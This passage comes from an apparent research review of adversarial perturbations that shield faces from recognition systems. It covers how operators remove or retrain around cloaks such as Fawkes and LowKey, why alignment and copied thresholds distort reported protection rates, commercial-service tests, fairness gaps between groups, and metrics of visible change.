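The operator can also keep the recogniser and remove the perturbation. One family of methods uses diffusion models, the image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) explains that the method adds random noise to the photograph in stages, which masks the faint perturbation, and the model then removes the noise to produce a plausible clean photograph. Some of the perturbation survives if too little noise is added, but too much forces the model to generate parts of the face itself, which may change who the photograph shows.

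The operator can also train a network to undo a particular tool's cloaking, by cloaking a collection of clean faces with that tool and teaching the network to recover the originals. This requires the same access to the tool as retraining the recogniser, but the operator can put the cleaning network in front of any recogniser without changing the recogniser.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Invertible Threat*, tested three ways of removing perturbations from a standard collection of news photographs. After cleaning, Fawkes had protection rates of 10.1% to 23.1%, while Chameleon, a newer tool that makes a personal mask for each user, had rates of 22.0% to 70.0%. The comparison doesn't include a rate for Fawkes before cleaning, so some of its pictures may already have been recognisable.

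Cloaked pictures also retain information about the face. For *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026), researchers cloaked portraits with Fawkes at medium strength, computed their embeddings and generated new faces from these. Although the cloak had shifted the embeddings, the MobileFace recogniser still often accepted the generated faces as the people in the portraits.

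Some perturbations are harder to remove. *AEGIS* (2025) protects three-dimensional face avatars and tests that protection against 49 ways of degrading or cleaning the images, including face restoration software. For the version with smaller visible changes, the recogniser verified an average of 4.8% of the treated avatars as the right person, and 15.0% after the most aggressive cleaning. However, these results are for avatars rather than photographs, and most of the treatments were general-purpose. A network trained on the tool's own output would be a harder test.

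Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of protective perturbations that designers have responded by moving the signal into coarser patterns that compression and restoration tend to preserve. Makeup and other visible changes resist cleaning because they look like part of the picture. Neither approach stops the operator from switching to another recogniser. Zhang and colleagues call for future benchmarks to test both restoration and changes of recogniser, because a user who has posted a picture cannot adjust it to a new countermeasure.

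### Could a secret key stop retraining?

All users of Fawkes or LowKey rely on the same public procedure, so an operator who learns to resist one person's cloaks can resist everyone's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues considered whether each user could add secret randomness, so that learning to resist one user's cloaks would not help against another's. They called this an open problem and said the randomness would not help against an operator who waits for a better recogniser.

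ARFP, a method by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, uses a network to make each perturbation from the photograph and a secret 256-bit key. During training, a second network tries to remove the perturbations, and the first learns to make them difficult to remove. ARFP kept protection rates of 86.5% to 93.4% after the three cleaning methods. The training against the second network mattered more than the key. Without that training, the rate after the strongest attack fell from 91.2% to 24.5%, compared with 41.2% without the key.

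This is encouraging evidence that the cloaks resist cleaning, but it does not settle whether they resist retraining. An operator can generate thousands of keys, cloak clean faces with all of them and train a recogniser on the results. The training only has to make the recogniser ignore the kinds of change that the tool makes under any key, so the operator doesn't need to know which key the user chose. A key would prevent this only if different keys changed such different features that training on some didn't help with the rest. A perturbation can vary only so much between keys if it must stay faint and still transfer to unknown recognisers.

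Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not run this test, and they claim no formal guarantee. They measured how often recognisers identified the protected pictures, but did not test a later clean snapshot against protected references. ARFP lets the user restore the original with the key, which creates another risk because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, other people may also try to reverse the change.

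### Protection for a year

The argument is about lasting protection, but some people need protection only for a limited time. A journalist may want to stay unidentified until an investigation is published, or a tenant until a dispute is over. For them, the cloak only has to defeat the recognisers in use over the next few months.

Whether a cloak is likely to protect a user depends heavily on how long the protection must last. Suppose that each year there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that the operator adopts a recogniser or countermeasure that defeats the cloak. The chance that the protection survives *n* years is then 0.7ⁿ, which is 70% after one year, 17% after five and 3% after ten. A user who needs protection for only one year would probably be safe, even though the cloak would almost certainly fail eventually.

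The experiments make this less reassuring. The operator does not have to wait, because it can retrain on the tool's output, and it may have done so before the user posts anything. Upgrading a large database is not necessarily expensive either. Assuming a graphics processor can embed 1,000 faces a second and costs $2 an hour, computing new embeddings for 60 billion photographs would take about 16,700 processor hours and cost about $33,000. Storage and data transfer would add to this, but the total is small for a company that sells searches to governments.

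Recent results for new tools are evidence of short-term protection at best. For example, *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* reports that, in a test with 500 celebrities, FACECLOAK prevented the correct person from being the top match for about 81% of probes. The six recognisers in that test already existed and had not been trained against the tool. Users also have no way to know when the protection ends, because the operator does not tell the people in its database about a new recogniser and the photograph looks the same as before.

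Whether a year of protection is enough also depends on the harm that identification could cause. Late identification does no damage if the dispute is over and nobody cares any longer who was in the picture, but a person who attended a demonstration may still face consequences years later from a new government or employer.

### The dispute over false security

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think a weak cloak can do harm. Trust in the tool may lead some privacy-conscious people to post photographs they would otherwise have withheld, and once the cloak fails, they are worse off than if the tool had never existed. The researchers see laws against invasive face recognition as the only real remedy.

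Lagogiannis and colleagues, who built privacy filters that imitate Instagram filters, call this critique "valid" but reject its standard of success. They argue that a private person has far fewer resources than a government or a large company, so demanding a guarantee would rule out every defence available to the weaker side. They judge the filters by four other aims. Their example is a man who has a professional profile online and takes part in political activism under pseudonyms.

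A clean picture from a street camera is less likely to match the filtered pictures on a person's pseudonymous accounts, but those pictures are as fixed as any other cloaked reference. The system's operator can also put the same filter on the street picture, and Lagogiannis and colleagues found that protection falls when both pictures carry it. They made 80 filters, so the operator might have to try 80 versions of the street picture, which is easy in a search for one person but more burdensome in a search for millions. The researchers suggest that a very large supply of filters could work like a one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key only once, but say the idea needs testing.

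Lagogiannis and colleagues expect that overcoming a filter will require an analyst's attention, which would slow down mass surveillance. The retraining experiment suggests otherwise for Fawkes and LowKey, because the operator retrained once and the new extractor then handled every user's photographs automatically. A large variety of filters might make more work for the operator, but only if training on some of them did not help with others.

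Someone whose pictures look like ordinary Instagram posts can deny trying to evade face recognition and say they just like the effect. That excuse is weaker for users of Fawkes and LowKey, because a detector found their cloaks almost without error. The AuraMask study did not test whether a detector could distinguish its filters from the Instagram effects they imitate.

Evading face recognition can be a form of protest. Lawyers can use the number of people who do it to help show that surveillance causes harm, and later improvements in recognition cannot undo that evidence. But protest fits poorly with deniability, because it works only if others can tell that it is protest.

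Neither side expects cloaks to last, and both want users to know the limits. Lagogiannis and colleagues' defence is conditional on clear warnings to users. A commentary in ICLR Blogposts takes a middle position. It accepts the case against poisoning and the need for legislation, but argues that a technical stopgap would still be welcome because laws are slow and differ between countries. It also notes that reviewers of the original study were reluctant to accept such a final conclusion.

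What divides them is partly a question of fact, namely what people would do without the tool. Let *s* be the share of its users who would otherwise have posted nothing, and *q* the share whom the cloak protects. Assume that uncloaked pictures always lead to identification and that every identification does equal harm. Without the tool, a share 1 − *s* of these people can be identified. With it, the share is 1 − *q*. The tool reduces the number of identifiable people only if

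*q* > *s*

If nearly everyone would have posted anyway, even a poor cloak does some good. If a fifth of users post only because they trust the cloak, it has to protect more than a fifth of all users. At the invented failure rate of 30% a year, a cloak that protects everyone at first would meet this condition for four years and fail it in the fifth. A warning can lower this share, *s*, by keeping the most vulnerable people from relying on the tool, if they read and believe it. Neither study measured how many people post more because they have a cloak.

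## How protection is measured, and why reported rates mislead

Whether a cloak does more good than harm depends on how many people it protects. Researchers report a protection rate measured in a laboratory, but this rate depends heavily on how they run the test. In one re-measurement, a set of altered photographs went unmatched 40.9% of the time when the software shrank each whole photograph to the recogniser's input size. The same photographs went unmatched 1.9% of the time when the software first found and aligned the face, as deployed systems do.

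### What the rate counts

For *N* altered photographs and one recogniser, most papers compute

protection rate = (number of photographs *i* with cos(*f*(*P*(*x*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ)), *f*(*P*(*r*ᵢ))) < *t*) / *N*

Here *r*ᵢ is an unaltered photograph of the same person, *P* is the front end, and the other symbols are as before. Researchers choose the front end, the threshold and the comparison photograph, and each choice can change the result by tens of percentage points. They also choose which outcome to report, and many papers report impersonation, whereas the formula above measures dodging.

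A photograph usually counts as protected if the detector finds no face in it, because the system then has nothing to match. The protection rate is also measured per photograph rather than per person. If a method protects 90% of photographs and its failures are independent, a user who posts ten photographs has only a 35% chance that all ten escape a match.

### Thirteen methods and one that aligns

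Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen protection methods published from 2021 to 2026 were tested, reading the released code where possible. Only the evaluation of TIP-IM, from 2021, finds the face and aligns it before scoring. Seven others shrink the whole photograph, and four crop a box around the face and resize it. The Adv-CPG paper does not document this step. Three of the thirteen methods come without an evaluation script, so the finding that none after 2021 aligns the face applies only to methods whose evaluation is public.

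Reported rates are hard to compare across papers. The Adv-CPG and DiffAM papers both test an older method, AMT-GAN, on the same collection of celebrity portraits with nominally the same thresholds, but one reports a success rate of 77.0% against the recogniser IRSE50 and the other reports 53.3%. Neither paper documents the choice that caused the difference.

Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect of the front end alone by scoring the same altered files twice, once after shrinking the whole photograph and once after detecting, aligning and cropping the face. They put the unaltered comparison photograph through the same steps and set a separate threshold for each front end to give both a false-accept rate of 1%. The table gives the dodging rates for plain MI-FGSM and for SSM-Attack, their earlier method, which concentrates its changes on the face.

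| Recognisers and photographs | MI-FGSM, whole photograph | MI-FGSM, aligned face | SSM-Attack, whole photograph | SSM-Attack, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four older recognisers, 1,000 portraits | 54.8% | 24.4% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
| Four older recognisers, 150 celebrity portraits | 72.3% | 34.3% | 97.8% | 89.3% |
| Three newer recognisers, 1,000 portraits | 40.9% | 1.9% | 75.5% | 35.1% |

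On the older recognisers, MI-FGSM loses more than half of its measured protection, while SSM-Attack loses only a little. On the newer ones, which no attack had used as a surrogate, even SSM-Attack loses more than half. The first and last rows use the same portraits and perturbations.

### Why alignment weakens a perturbation

Parlayıcı and colleagues added the steps of the realistic front end one at a time, on 300 portraits, and found that resampling reduced protection much more than cropping or rotation did. Resampling computes the pixels of the small picture from those of the large one. For MI-FGSM, cropping lowered the protection rate by 4.7 points, rotation by 1.5 and resampling by 26.6. For SSM-Attack, the reductions were 0.4, 0.4 and 9.5 points.

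Resampling weakens a perturbation in two ways. The half-pixel test described earlier showed the first, which is that MI-FGSM's fine speckle depends on which pixels the software reads. Suppose the software shrinks a picture 224 pixels wide to 112 by keeping every second column. The discarded columns have no influence on the network, so the user's program alters only the columns that are kept. If the operator's crop starts one column further to the right, the network receives only unaltered columns and the perturbation has no effect. Real software usually blends neighbouring pixels, which makes the loss less abrupt. FaceNet does not share a sampling grid with its surrogates, so MI-FGSM lost only 2.7 points to misalignment there, compared with 53.4 on IR152.

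A coarser perturbation still works after the shift but can become less effective when the scale changes. The portraits in the main test were 256 pixels wide, so shrinking the whole picture to 112 pixels turns about 2.29 original pixels into one. The aligned crop covers only about 199 pixels, which reduces the ratio to 1.78. The face and the patches of the perturbation therefore reach the network 1.28 times larger than the program was designed for. In a controlled test on IR152, SSM-Attack succeeded with 95.3% of pictures when the scale matched, 71.0% when the face was 1.28 times too large and 52.3% when it was 1.47 times too large. MI-FGSM had already lost its effect at the matching scale because the grid was different.

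These two weaknesses need different remedies. When Parlayıcı and colleagues made a uniform perturbation coarser, the loss from a half-pixel shift fell from 31.2 points to 0.4. When they instead kept the fine grain and concentrated the changes on the face, the loss from the realistic front end fell from 21.7 points to 6.9.

### Different detectors, different crops

Operators also use different face detectors. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues isolated the effect of this choice by using the same ArcFace model for both the user and the operator. They perturbed 3,000 celebrity photographs with LowKey, MI-FGSM and TIP-IM, using each of seven detectors in turn, and then cropped the perturbed photographs with each of the seven, as an operator would.

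Nearly every altered photograph escaped a match when the user and the operator used the same face detector. Only 22% escaped when LowKey used the MediaPipe detector and the operator used the one in OpenCV, even though the user knew every weight of the recogniser. Protection fell most when the two detectors' crops differed most. Switching between MTCNN and RetinaFace, which draw similar boxes, made little difference, as did changing the resizing formula.

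Croft and colleagues used a collection that was already aligned and left alignment out of their experiment. A system that aligns every face to the same template should be less sensitive to the choice of detector. As expected, Parlayıcı and colleagues found little difference in MI-FGSM's rate, which was 24.4% with MTCNN and 25.2% with RetinaFace. But those two detectors also agreed in Croft and colleagues' study, so this is weak evidence about the effect of switching to OpenCV.

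A perturbation can also move the face detector's box. In the test by Croft and colleagues, the boxes before and after the alteration overlapped by about 93%. That small shift raised the similarity between a LowKey picture and its original from −0.58 to −0.30, which weakened the user's protection. Parlayıcı and colleagues found instead that displaced landmarks increased protection by 2 to 4 points. Their explanation is that moving the crop weakens a perturbation computed for that exact crop but not one computed for the whole photograph, and that a badly aligned face is harder to recognise.

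Users can prepare for an unknown detector. Croft and colleagues averaged the program's objective over nine front ends at every step, five with different detectors and four with different resizing. This raised the share of LowKey pictures that evaded recognition after OpenCV cropped the face from 66% to 90%.

### A measure without a threshold

A success rate is a poor ruler for comparing front ends, because it registers only the photographs that cross the threshold. Suppose the threshold for a 1% false-accept rate is 0.31 for whole photographs and 0.27 for aligned faces, and three altered photographs have these similarities to their originals (the similarities are invented):

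| Photograph | Whole photograph, threshold 0.31 | Aligned face, threshold 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, protected | 0.15, protected |
| B | 0.29, protected | 0.34, matched |
| C | 0.55, matched | 0.60, matched |

Alignment raises all three similarities by 0.05, but only B crosses the match threshold, so the protection rate falls from 67% to 33%. In a collection of pictures like A and C, the rate would stay the same even though every perturbation had become weaker by the same amount.

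Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore report the change in similarity itself:

Δcos = cos(whole photograph) − cos(aligned face)

A negative value means that the whole-photograph test overstates protection. In the example, Δcos is −0.05 for every picture.

Δcos does not depend on the study's thresholds, as B shows. If the margin is the threshold minus the similarity, B's margin goes from 0.31 − 0.29 = 0.02 to 0.27 − 0.34 = −0.07, a change of −0.09. Part of that change comes only from the lower threshold. An unaltered photograph always has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its margin goes from 0.31 − 1 = −0.69 to 0.27 − 1 = −0.73, a change of −0.04. Subtracting this from B's change leaves −0.05, which is the first similarity minus the second (0.29 − 0.34).

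For MI-FGSM, the average Δcos was −0.109 on the four older recognisers and −0.239 on the three newer ones. For SSM-Attack, it was −0.013 and −0.142. The −0.013 looks negligible partly because MobileFace moved in the opposite direction from the other three older recognisers, which averaged −0.063. Δcos compares test procedures and does not measure privacy. Nobody can convert a Δcos of −0.05 into a number of people identified without a threshold and a population to search.

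### Perturbations made for the aligned face

If a perturbation depends on the pixel grid it was computed on, one made for the aligned face should do badly on whole photographs. TIP-IM can be used to test this because it computes the perturbation on the aligned 112-pixel square and then transfers it back into the full photograph. The perturbation moves the face's embedding away from the user's and towards that of one of several candidate strangers.

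Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded their prediction before running the experiment, and it held. TIP-IM protected 17.8% of photographs in the usual whole-photograph test and 42.9% after alignment, so the usual test understated the protection rate by 25.2 points. On MobileFace the rate rose from 5.7% to 46.3%. The error also changes which method looks best. In a comparison on 300 portraits, TIP-IM trailed MI-FGSM by 42.4 points with whole photographs but was slightly ahead with aligned faces. In a further run with the same budget and number of steps for both methods, Δcos was +0.184 for TIP-IM and −0.046 for MI-FGSM, so a difference in budget does not explain the reversal.

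Other methods can benefit from the same idea by computing the perturbation through the alignment step, as LowKey did in 2021 and later methods did not. The version by Parlayıcı and colleagues also moves the landmarks by a random pixel or two at each iteration, because different detectors place them differently. In about half the iterations it uses the whole photograph instead of the aligned face, so that the perturbation works with either input.

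Making the perturbations alignment-aware raised MI-FGSM's protection rate on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%, and SSM-Attack's from 86.0% to 98.2%. Random rescaling, which uses no knowledge of the landmarks, raised SSM-Attack's rate only to 92.2%, about half of the gain. On the three newer recognisers, where plain MI-FGSM had almost entirely failed, the alignment-aware version protected 47.3% of photographs. The low rates in the re-measurement therefore reflect perturbations made for the wrong input, and do not show that a realistic front end removes perturbations in general.

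### Four thresholds copied since 2021

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each of the older recognisers. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced these thresholds to code released in July 2021 for Adv-Makeup, a method that paints adversarial eye shadow onto a face. Seven later code bases repeat them to six decimal places. Neither the Adv-Makeup paper nor any of the later papers explains how the thresholds were chosen.

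The thresholds are supposed to accept 1% of pairs of strangers as matches. To test this, the researchers compared 500 unaltered portraits with one another, which gives 124,750 pairs.

| Recogniser | Copied threshold | Correct for aligned faces | Correct for whole photographs | False accepts with the copied threshold, aligned | False accepts with the copied threshold, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
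| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The copied thresholds work fairly well for aligned faces but are too low for whole photographs. Photographs of two strangers share framing and often a similar background, which makes their embeddings more alike, so the threshold must be higher to distinguish the two people.

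A paper that reports both dodging and impersonation rates at too low a threshold understates the first and overstates the second. For example, an altered whole photograph might have a similarity of 0.35 to its original on MobileFace. It matches at the copied threshold of 0.302, so the paper counts a failure to dodge, but at the correct threshold of 0.402 it does not match and counts as protected. If 0.35 were instead its similarity to a chosen stranger, the photograph would count as a successful impersonation at the copied threshold but not at the correct one.

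For dodging, the copied thresholds hid part of the damage from alignment. MI-FGSM appeared to lose 19.3 points with the realistic front end, but it lost 30.5 when the thresholds were correct. For impersonation, the thresholds explain most of the error. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran AMT-GAN and DiffAM, which disguise a perturbation as makeup, and scored them on whole photographs. Correcting the thresholds cut AMT-GAN's rate from 30.2% to 14.1% and DiffAM's from 31.6% to 14.7%. With the correct thresholds, alignment made no clear difference to AMT-GAN and slightly helped DiffAM.

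Even a newly calculated threshold can fail when face images are prepared differently. At a threshold that accepts 1% of strangers on aligned faces, the three newer recognisers accepted between 2.6% and 8.9% on box-shaped crops, which four of the surveyed methods use.

### The user's other photographs

Most papers compare an altered photograph with its own original, but the operator would rarely have that original and is more likely to hold other pictures of the same person. Parlayıcı and colleagues repeated the test for 142 celebrities, using one to nine other photographs of each, and counted a success only if the altered photograph matched none of them.

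After alignment, MI-FGSM protected 37.2% of the celebrities' pictures against their own originals and 64.6% against the other photographs. For SSM-Attack, the rates were 90.0% and 96.0%. The usual comparison, with the originals, therefore understated protection here. The threshold also has to rise with the number of references, because each one gives a stranger another chance to match. On IR152 with whole photographs, it rose from 0.228 for one reference to 0.322 for nine.

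An operator who wants a list of candidates can accept more false matches. At a false-accept rate of 10%, MI-FGSM's protection against the other photographs fell to 42.8%. None of these tests searched a large collection of different people, which is what Clearview or PimEyes does.

### Two commercial services

Parlayıcı and colleagues submitted about 100 altered photographs to Face++ and to Amazon's Rekognition. Both services detect and align faces themselves.

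| Attack | Laboratory, whole photograph | Laboratory, aligned face | Face++ | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
| MI-FGSM, alignment-aware | 76.0% | 65.0% | 56.6% | 54.0% |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |
| SSM-Attack, alignment-aware | 99.0% | 99.0% | 88.9% | 74.0% |

SSM-Attack scored perfectly in the whole-photograph test but only 18.0% on Rekognition, where even the aligned test had greatly overestimated protection. Making perturbations for the aligned face raised protection rates on both services by 27 to 56 percentage points.

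The Rekognition figures use a threshold of 80, the value Amazon documents for a match. None of 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10, so every threshold from 10 to 90 has a measured false-accept rate of zero. Depending on which of these thresholds is used, the best attack's protection rate ranges from 21% to 78%. On Face++, the researchers could set the threshold at a false-accept rate of 1%, but with only 99 photographs, the protection rate for MI-FGSM, measured at 13.1%, could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%.

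### How far the re-measurement goes

Parlayıcı and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since SSM-Attack is their own method and was under review elsewhere when they wrote. They disclose this, and add that their paper on SSM-Attack reports its results with the whole-photograph test and the copied thresholds. The correction lowers SSM-Attack's rate by 6.9 points, but makes the method look sturdy beside plain MI-FGSM, which dates from 2018. DI-FGSM, the older method with random resizing, is a tougher comparison, since alignment lowered its rate by only 10.8 points.

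MI-FGSM's loss also depends on how the researchers scaled pixel values when generating the pictures. In the main set, they used the wrong scaling for one surrogate, FaceNet. When they repeated the attack with the correct scaling, MI-FGSM lost 36% of its protection on the older recognisers instead of 56%, but it still lost 71% to 93% on the newer ones. SSM-Attack's drop shrinks to 2.1 points if the test scales pixel values as the published code of other methods does.

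MobileFace's similarities often moved in the opposite direction from those of the other recognisers, and the difference in thresholds explains only part of this. The DiffAM result is uncertain, because the researchers' run reached 31.6% with the copied thresholds, while the original paper reports 75.79%. DiffAM's own scoring code gave nearly the same low figure on the same pictures, so the gap arose when the pictures were made. Trying all five makeup styles named in the release closed only 15% of the gap.

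The best-supported result is narrow. Tests on whole photographs give wrong success rates for dodging, which can be too high or too low. The researchers found this on three collections of photographs, with two detectors and with the complete front end of a public recognition library written by others. For impersonation, they found no loss from alignment once the thresholds were correct.

### Compression and resizing by platforms

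A social network usually shrinks and compresses the user's picture before it reaches the operator's recogniser. JPEG compression divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds off the fine ones most heavily. Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* that this compression can greatly weaken perturbations of faces. To counter this, they shrink the picture and enlarge it again while computing the perturbation, which leaves less fine detail for JPEG to remove.

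How much protection a perturbation loses under JPEG compression depends on how fine its pattern is. Parlayıcı and colleagues saved altered portraits at a JPEG quality of 30 out of 100, which is severe compression. MI-FGSM's protection rate fell from 55.9% to 28.7%, while SSM-Attack's fell only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Compression alone did not stop any unaltered portrait from matching. They used the whole-photograph test, so the figures do not include any extra loss from alignment after compression.

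*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* likewise reports that FACECLOAK's masks kept working after JPEG compression, blur, added noise and changes in brightness or contrast, though the effect varied with the recogniser and the kind of change. Extreme compression is a harder test. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) compressed face crops to between 512 and 1,024 bytes, and the standard formats removed more of the perturbation as the files got smaller. JPEG 2000 removed the most in almost every case. This matters much more for systems that store tiny face images than for ordinary uploads.

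There is little evidence from real platforms, because they do not publish how they process pictures. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes a test in which researchers uploaded 20 photographs by hand to Facebook, Instagram, WeChat, QQ and Weibo and downloaded them again. The protection survived, but the method generates a new identity for the face, which is a much larger change than a faint perturbation. *Three-in-One* (2024) instead simulates the platforms' processing, applying JPEG compression at quality 60, resizing and a slight blur while its program learns to make perturbations that withstand them. Whether the perturbations survive a real upload depends on how closely the simulation matches the platform's software.

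Other protective perturbations have fared worse. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) tested tools meant to stop image generators from editing a portrait or making it talk. Compressing the protected picture as a JPEG at quality 75, or halving its size, generally let the generators produce better results again. Those tools disrupt a different kind of network, so the finding suggests that protection against face recognition could weaken in the same way, but doesn't measure whether it does.

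### Unequal protection between groups

An average rate can hide large differences between groups of people. For example, if a hypothetical tool protected 90% of the white people in a test and 60% of everyone else, and four fifths of the test subjects were white, the paper would report 84%.

Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems*, looked for such differences in Face-Off and LowKey. They sampled 50 people for each of four racial labels and two sexes from a standard collection of news photographs. They used Face-Off to compute more than 80,000 impersonating perturbations on FaceNet, then tested how well these transferred to seven other recognisers, including Face++, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Rekognition.

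Impersonation succeeded most often for white faces on FaceNet and the other public models. On Azure, LowKey also generally worked better for white faces than for Black ones, and slightly better for women than for men. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that people in minority groups need stronger, and so more visible, perturbations to get the same protection from a recogniser whose weights they don't know.

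The likely cause is that FaceNet places the embeddings of faces with the same racial label near one another, and closer together for groups that are rarer in its training data. It therefore more often mistakes two different people in those groups for the same person. When faces were compared only within their own group, at a false-accept rate of one in a thousand, FaceNet recognised 95.9% of matching pairs of white faces but only 85.4% of matching pairs of Asian faces.

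When faces are packed tightly, the nearest stranger is close, so a small perturbation can be enough for a user to be mistaken for someone else. Minority faces did need smaller changes on FaceNet itself. But the program stops once it succeeds on the surrogate, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the smaller perturbations transfer less well. A user in a minority group can therefore get a picture that looks less altered and works on the surrogate but fails on the operator's system.

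The same geometry makes it easier to impersonate someone of one's own race or sex. LowKey does not target a particular person, but it also often left a face's embedding among those of the same group. An operator who can no longer identify the user may still be able to infer the user's race or sex from the embedding.

Training the recogniser on equal numbers of people from each group did not remove the differences. White faces still had the highest success rate, and women now had a higher rate than men, which the researchers could not explain. A training procedure designed for fairness reduced the gaps further but lowered accuracy. Users could not apply either remedy to an operator's system, although a toolmaker could use them to train its own surrogates. The size of the gaps is uncertain because automatic classifiers assigned the race and sex labels and some groups in the collection were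 very small.

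## Visible change: how it is measured and what protection costs

A perturbation can be numerically small, unnoticed, or noticed but acceptable to viewers. Papers often conflate these properties. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use a numerical limit on the change to represent a picture's usefulness to people. Wei and colleagues ask for pictures without perceptible artefacts so that they will be socially acceptable, although a viewer may well notice lipstick in a portrait and like it. This section covers size and visibility first, because whether users mind a visible change is a matter of opinion.

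### Pixel limits, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

The perturbation budget used so far is a per-pixel limit, the largest change allowed to any single value. A program can enforce it exactly, but a picture with one altered pixel can have the same largest change as a picture altered everywhere. Papers therefore often add the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends on the typical change:

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / RMS)

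The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared change. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change. If every pixel value on a 0–255 scale moves up or down by 16, the PSNR is 24 decibels, and halving the change adds 6.

Neither number depends on what the picture shows, but the structural similarity index (SSIM) does. The software moves a small window across both pictures, computes the following at each position and averages the results:

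SSIM = (2*μμ*′ + *C*₁)(2*c* + *C*₂) / ((*μ*² + *μ*′² + *C*₁)(*σ*² + *σ*′² + *C*₂))

Here *μ* is the average brightness in the window, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the brightness, which is large in strongly textured areas. A prime marks the altered picture. The covariance *c* measures how closely the two windows vary together, and the constants *C*₁ = 6.5 and *C*₂ = 58.5 keep the fraction stable in dark or smooth areas. Identical windows score 1.

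Take a smooth cheek with a standard deviation of 2 and a patch of hair with one of 40. Add the same speckle to both, so that every value goes up or down by 16 at random. The average brightness hardly changes, so the brightness terms cancel. The speckle adds 16² = 256 to *σ*′² and leaves *c* equal to *σ*²:

- cheek: (2 × 4 + 58.5) / (4 + 260 + 58.5) = 0.21
- hair: (2 × 1,600 + 58.5) / (1,600 + 1,856 + 58.5) = 0.93

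The speckle has the same per-pixel limit and PSNR on the cheek and in the hair. On the cheek, it is eight times as strong as the natural variation and looks like heavy grain, while in the hair it disappears among the strands. Brightening the whole cheek by 16 instead, from an average of 150 to 166, would give the same limit and PSNR but an SSIM of 0.99.

LPIPS, which LowKey uses to limit its changes, stands for learned perceptual image patch similarity. It runs both pictures through a network trained to recognise objects and adds up the differences between the network's intermediate results:

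LPIPS = Σₗ average of ‖*w*ₗ ⊙ (*φ*ₗ(*x*) − *φ*ₗ(*x*′))‖²

In LPIPS, *φ*ₗ(*x*) is the output of layer *l* at each position in the picture. The metric uses weights *w*ₗ fitted to people's judgements about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean a larger perceived difference.

LPIPS follows human judgement better than PSNR does, but its developers made it for images in general. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* points out that human vision seems to devote special resources to faces. PerceptFace, the paper's method, therefore adds a penalty for changes to the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, weighted by how sensitive people are to each. The penalty reduced the measured change in these regions by 40%. Without it, the method visibly enlarged one person's eyes and thinned another's lower lip, yet had a slightly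 better LPIPS score (0.055, compared with 0.059 with the penalty).

None of these scores has an agreed value at which people begin to notice a change.

### How much protection each budget buys

The first section gave MI-FGSM's success rates on 300 portraits at budgets of 8, 16 and 32. In that experiment, Parlayıcı and colleagues tested six budgets on both whole photographs and aligned faces. They report the aligned-face result as a drop from the whole-photograph rate, so the last column is the whole-photograph rate minus that drop.

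| Budget (out of 255) | Share of the full range | Protected, whole photograph | Protected, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.1% | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 4.7% | 25.2% | 14.2% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 59.6% | 37.4% |
| 21 | 8.2% | 84.5% | 64.4% |
| 26 | 10.2% | 93.2% | 82.5% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 96.3% | 91.1% |

Raising the budget from 16 to 21 adds 27 points with an aligned face, whereas raising it from 26 to 32 adds fewer than 9. With the realistic front end, which aligns the face, the user needs a budget 25% to 30% larger for the same protection. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives these estimates: protecting about 60% of portraits takes a budget of 16 in the whole-photograph test and about 20 with alignment, and protecting 84.5% takes 21 and about 27.

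Parlayıcı and colleagues also used a larger set of 1,000 portraits to measure the visible change caused by MI-FGSM at a budget of 16 and by their own SSM-Attack. The RMS values in the column below are converted from their PSNR figures.

| Attack | Largest change | RMS change | SSIM | LPIPS | Protected, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 16 | 12.5 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 24.4% |
| MI-FGSM, alignment-aware | 16 | 13.0 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 74.6% |
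| SSM-Attack | 26 | 9.9 | 0.890 | 0.112 | 86.0% |
| SSM-Attack, alignment-aware | 26 | 9.8 | 0.893 | 0.107 | 98.2% |

Better methods can thus increase protection without increasing visible change. Computing MI-FGSM's pattern for the aligned face tripled its protection rate and hardly affected the scores. The table also shows that the per-pixel limit can be misleading, since SSM-Attack makes the larger change by that measure but the smaller one by every other.

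Some of SSM-Attack's advantage comes from changing the background very little. The aligned crop covers about 61% of the photograph. Measured by squared change, roughly 97% of SSM-Attack's perturbation falls inside the crop, compared with 63% of MI-FGSM's. By a rough calculation from these figures, both attacks have an RMS change of about 12.5 inside the crop. SSM-Attack's pattern is softer and so less conspicuous on skin, but a score averaged over the whole photograph exaggerates the difference on the face.

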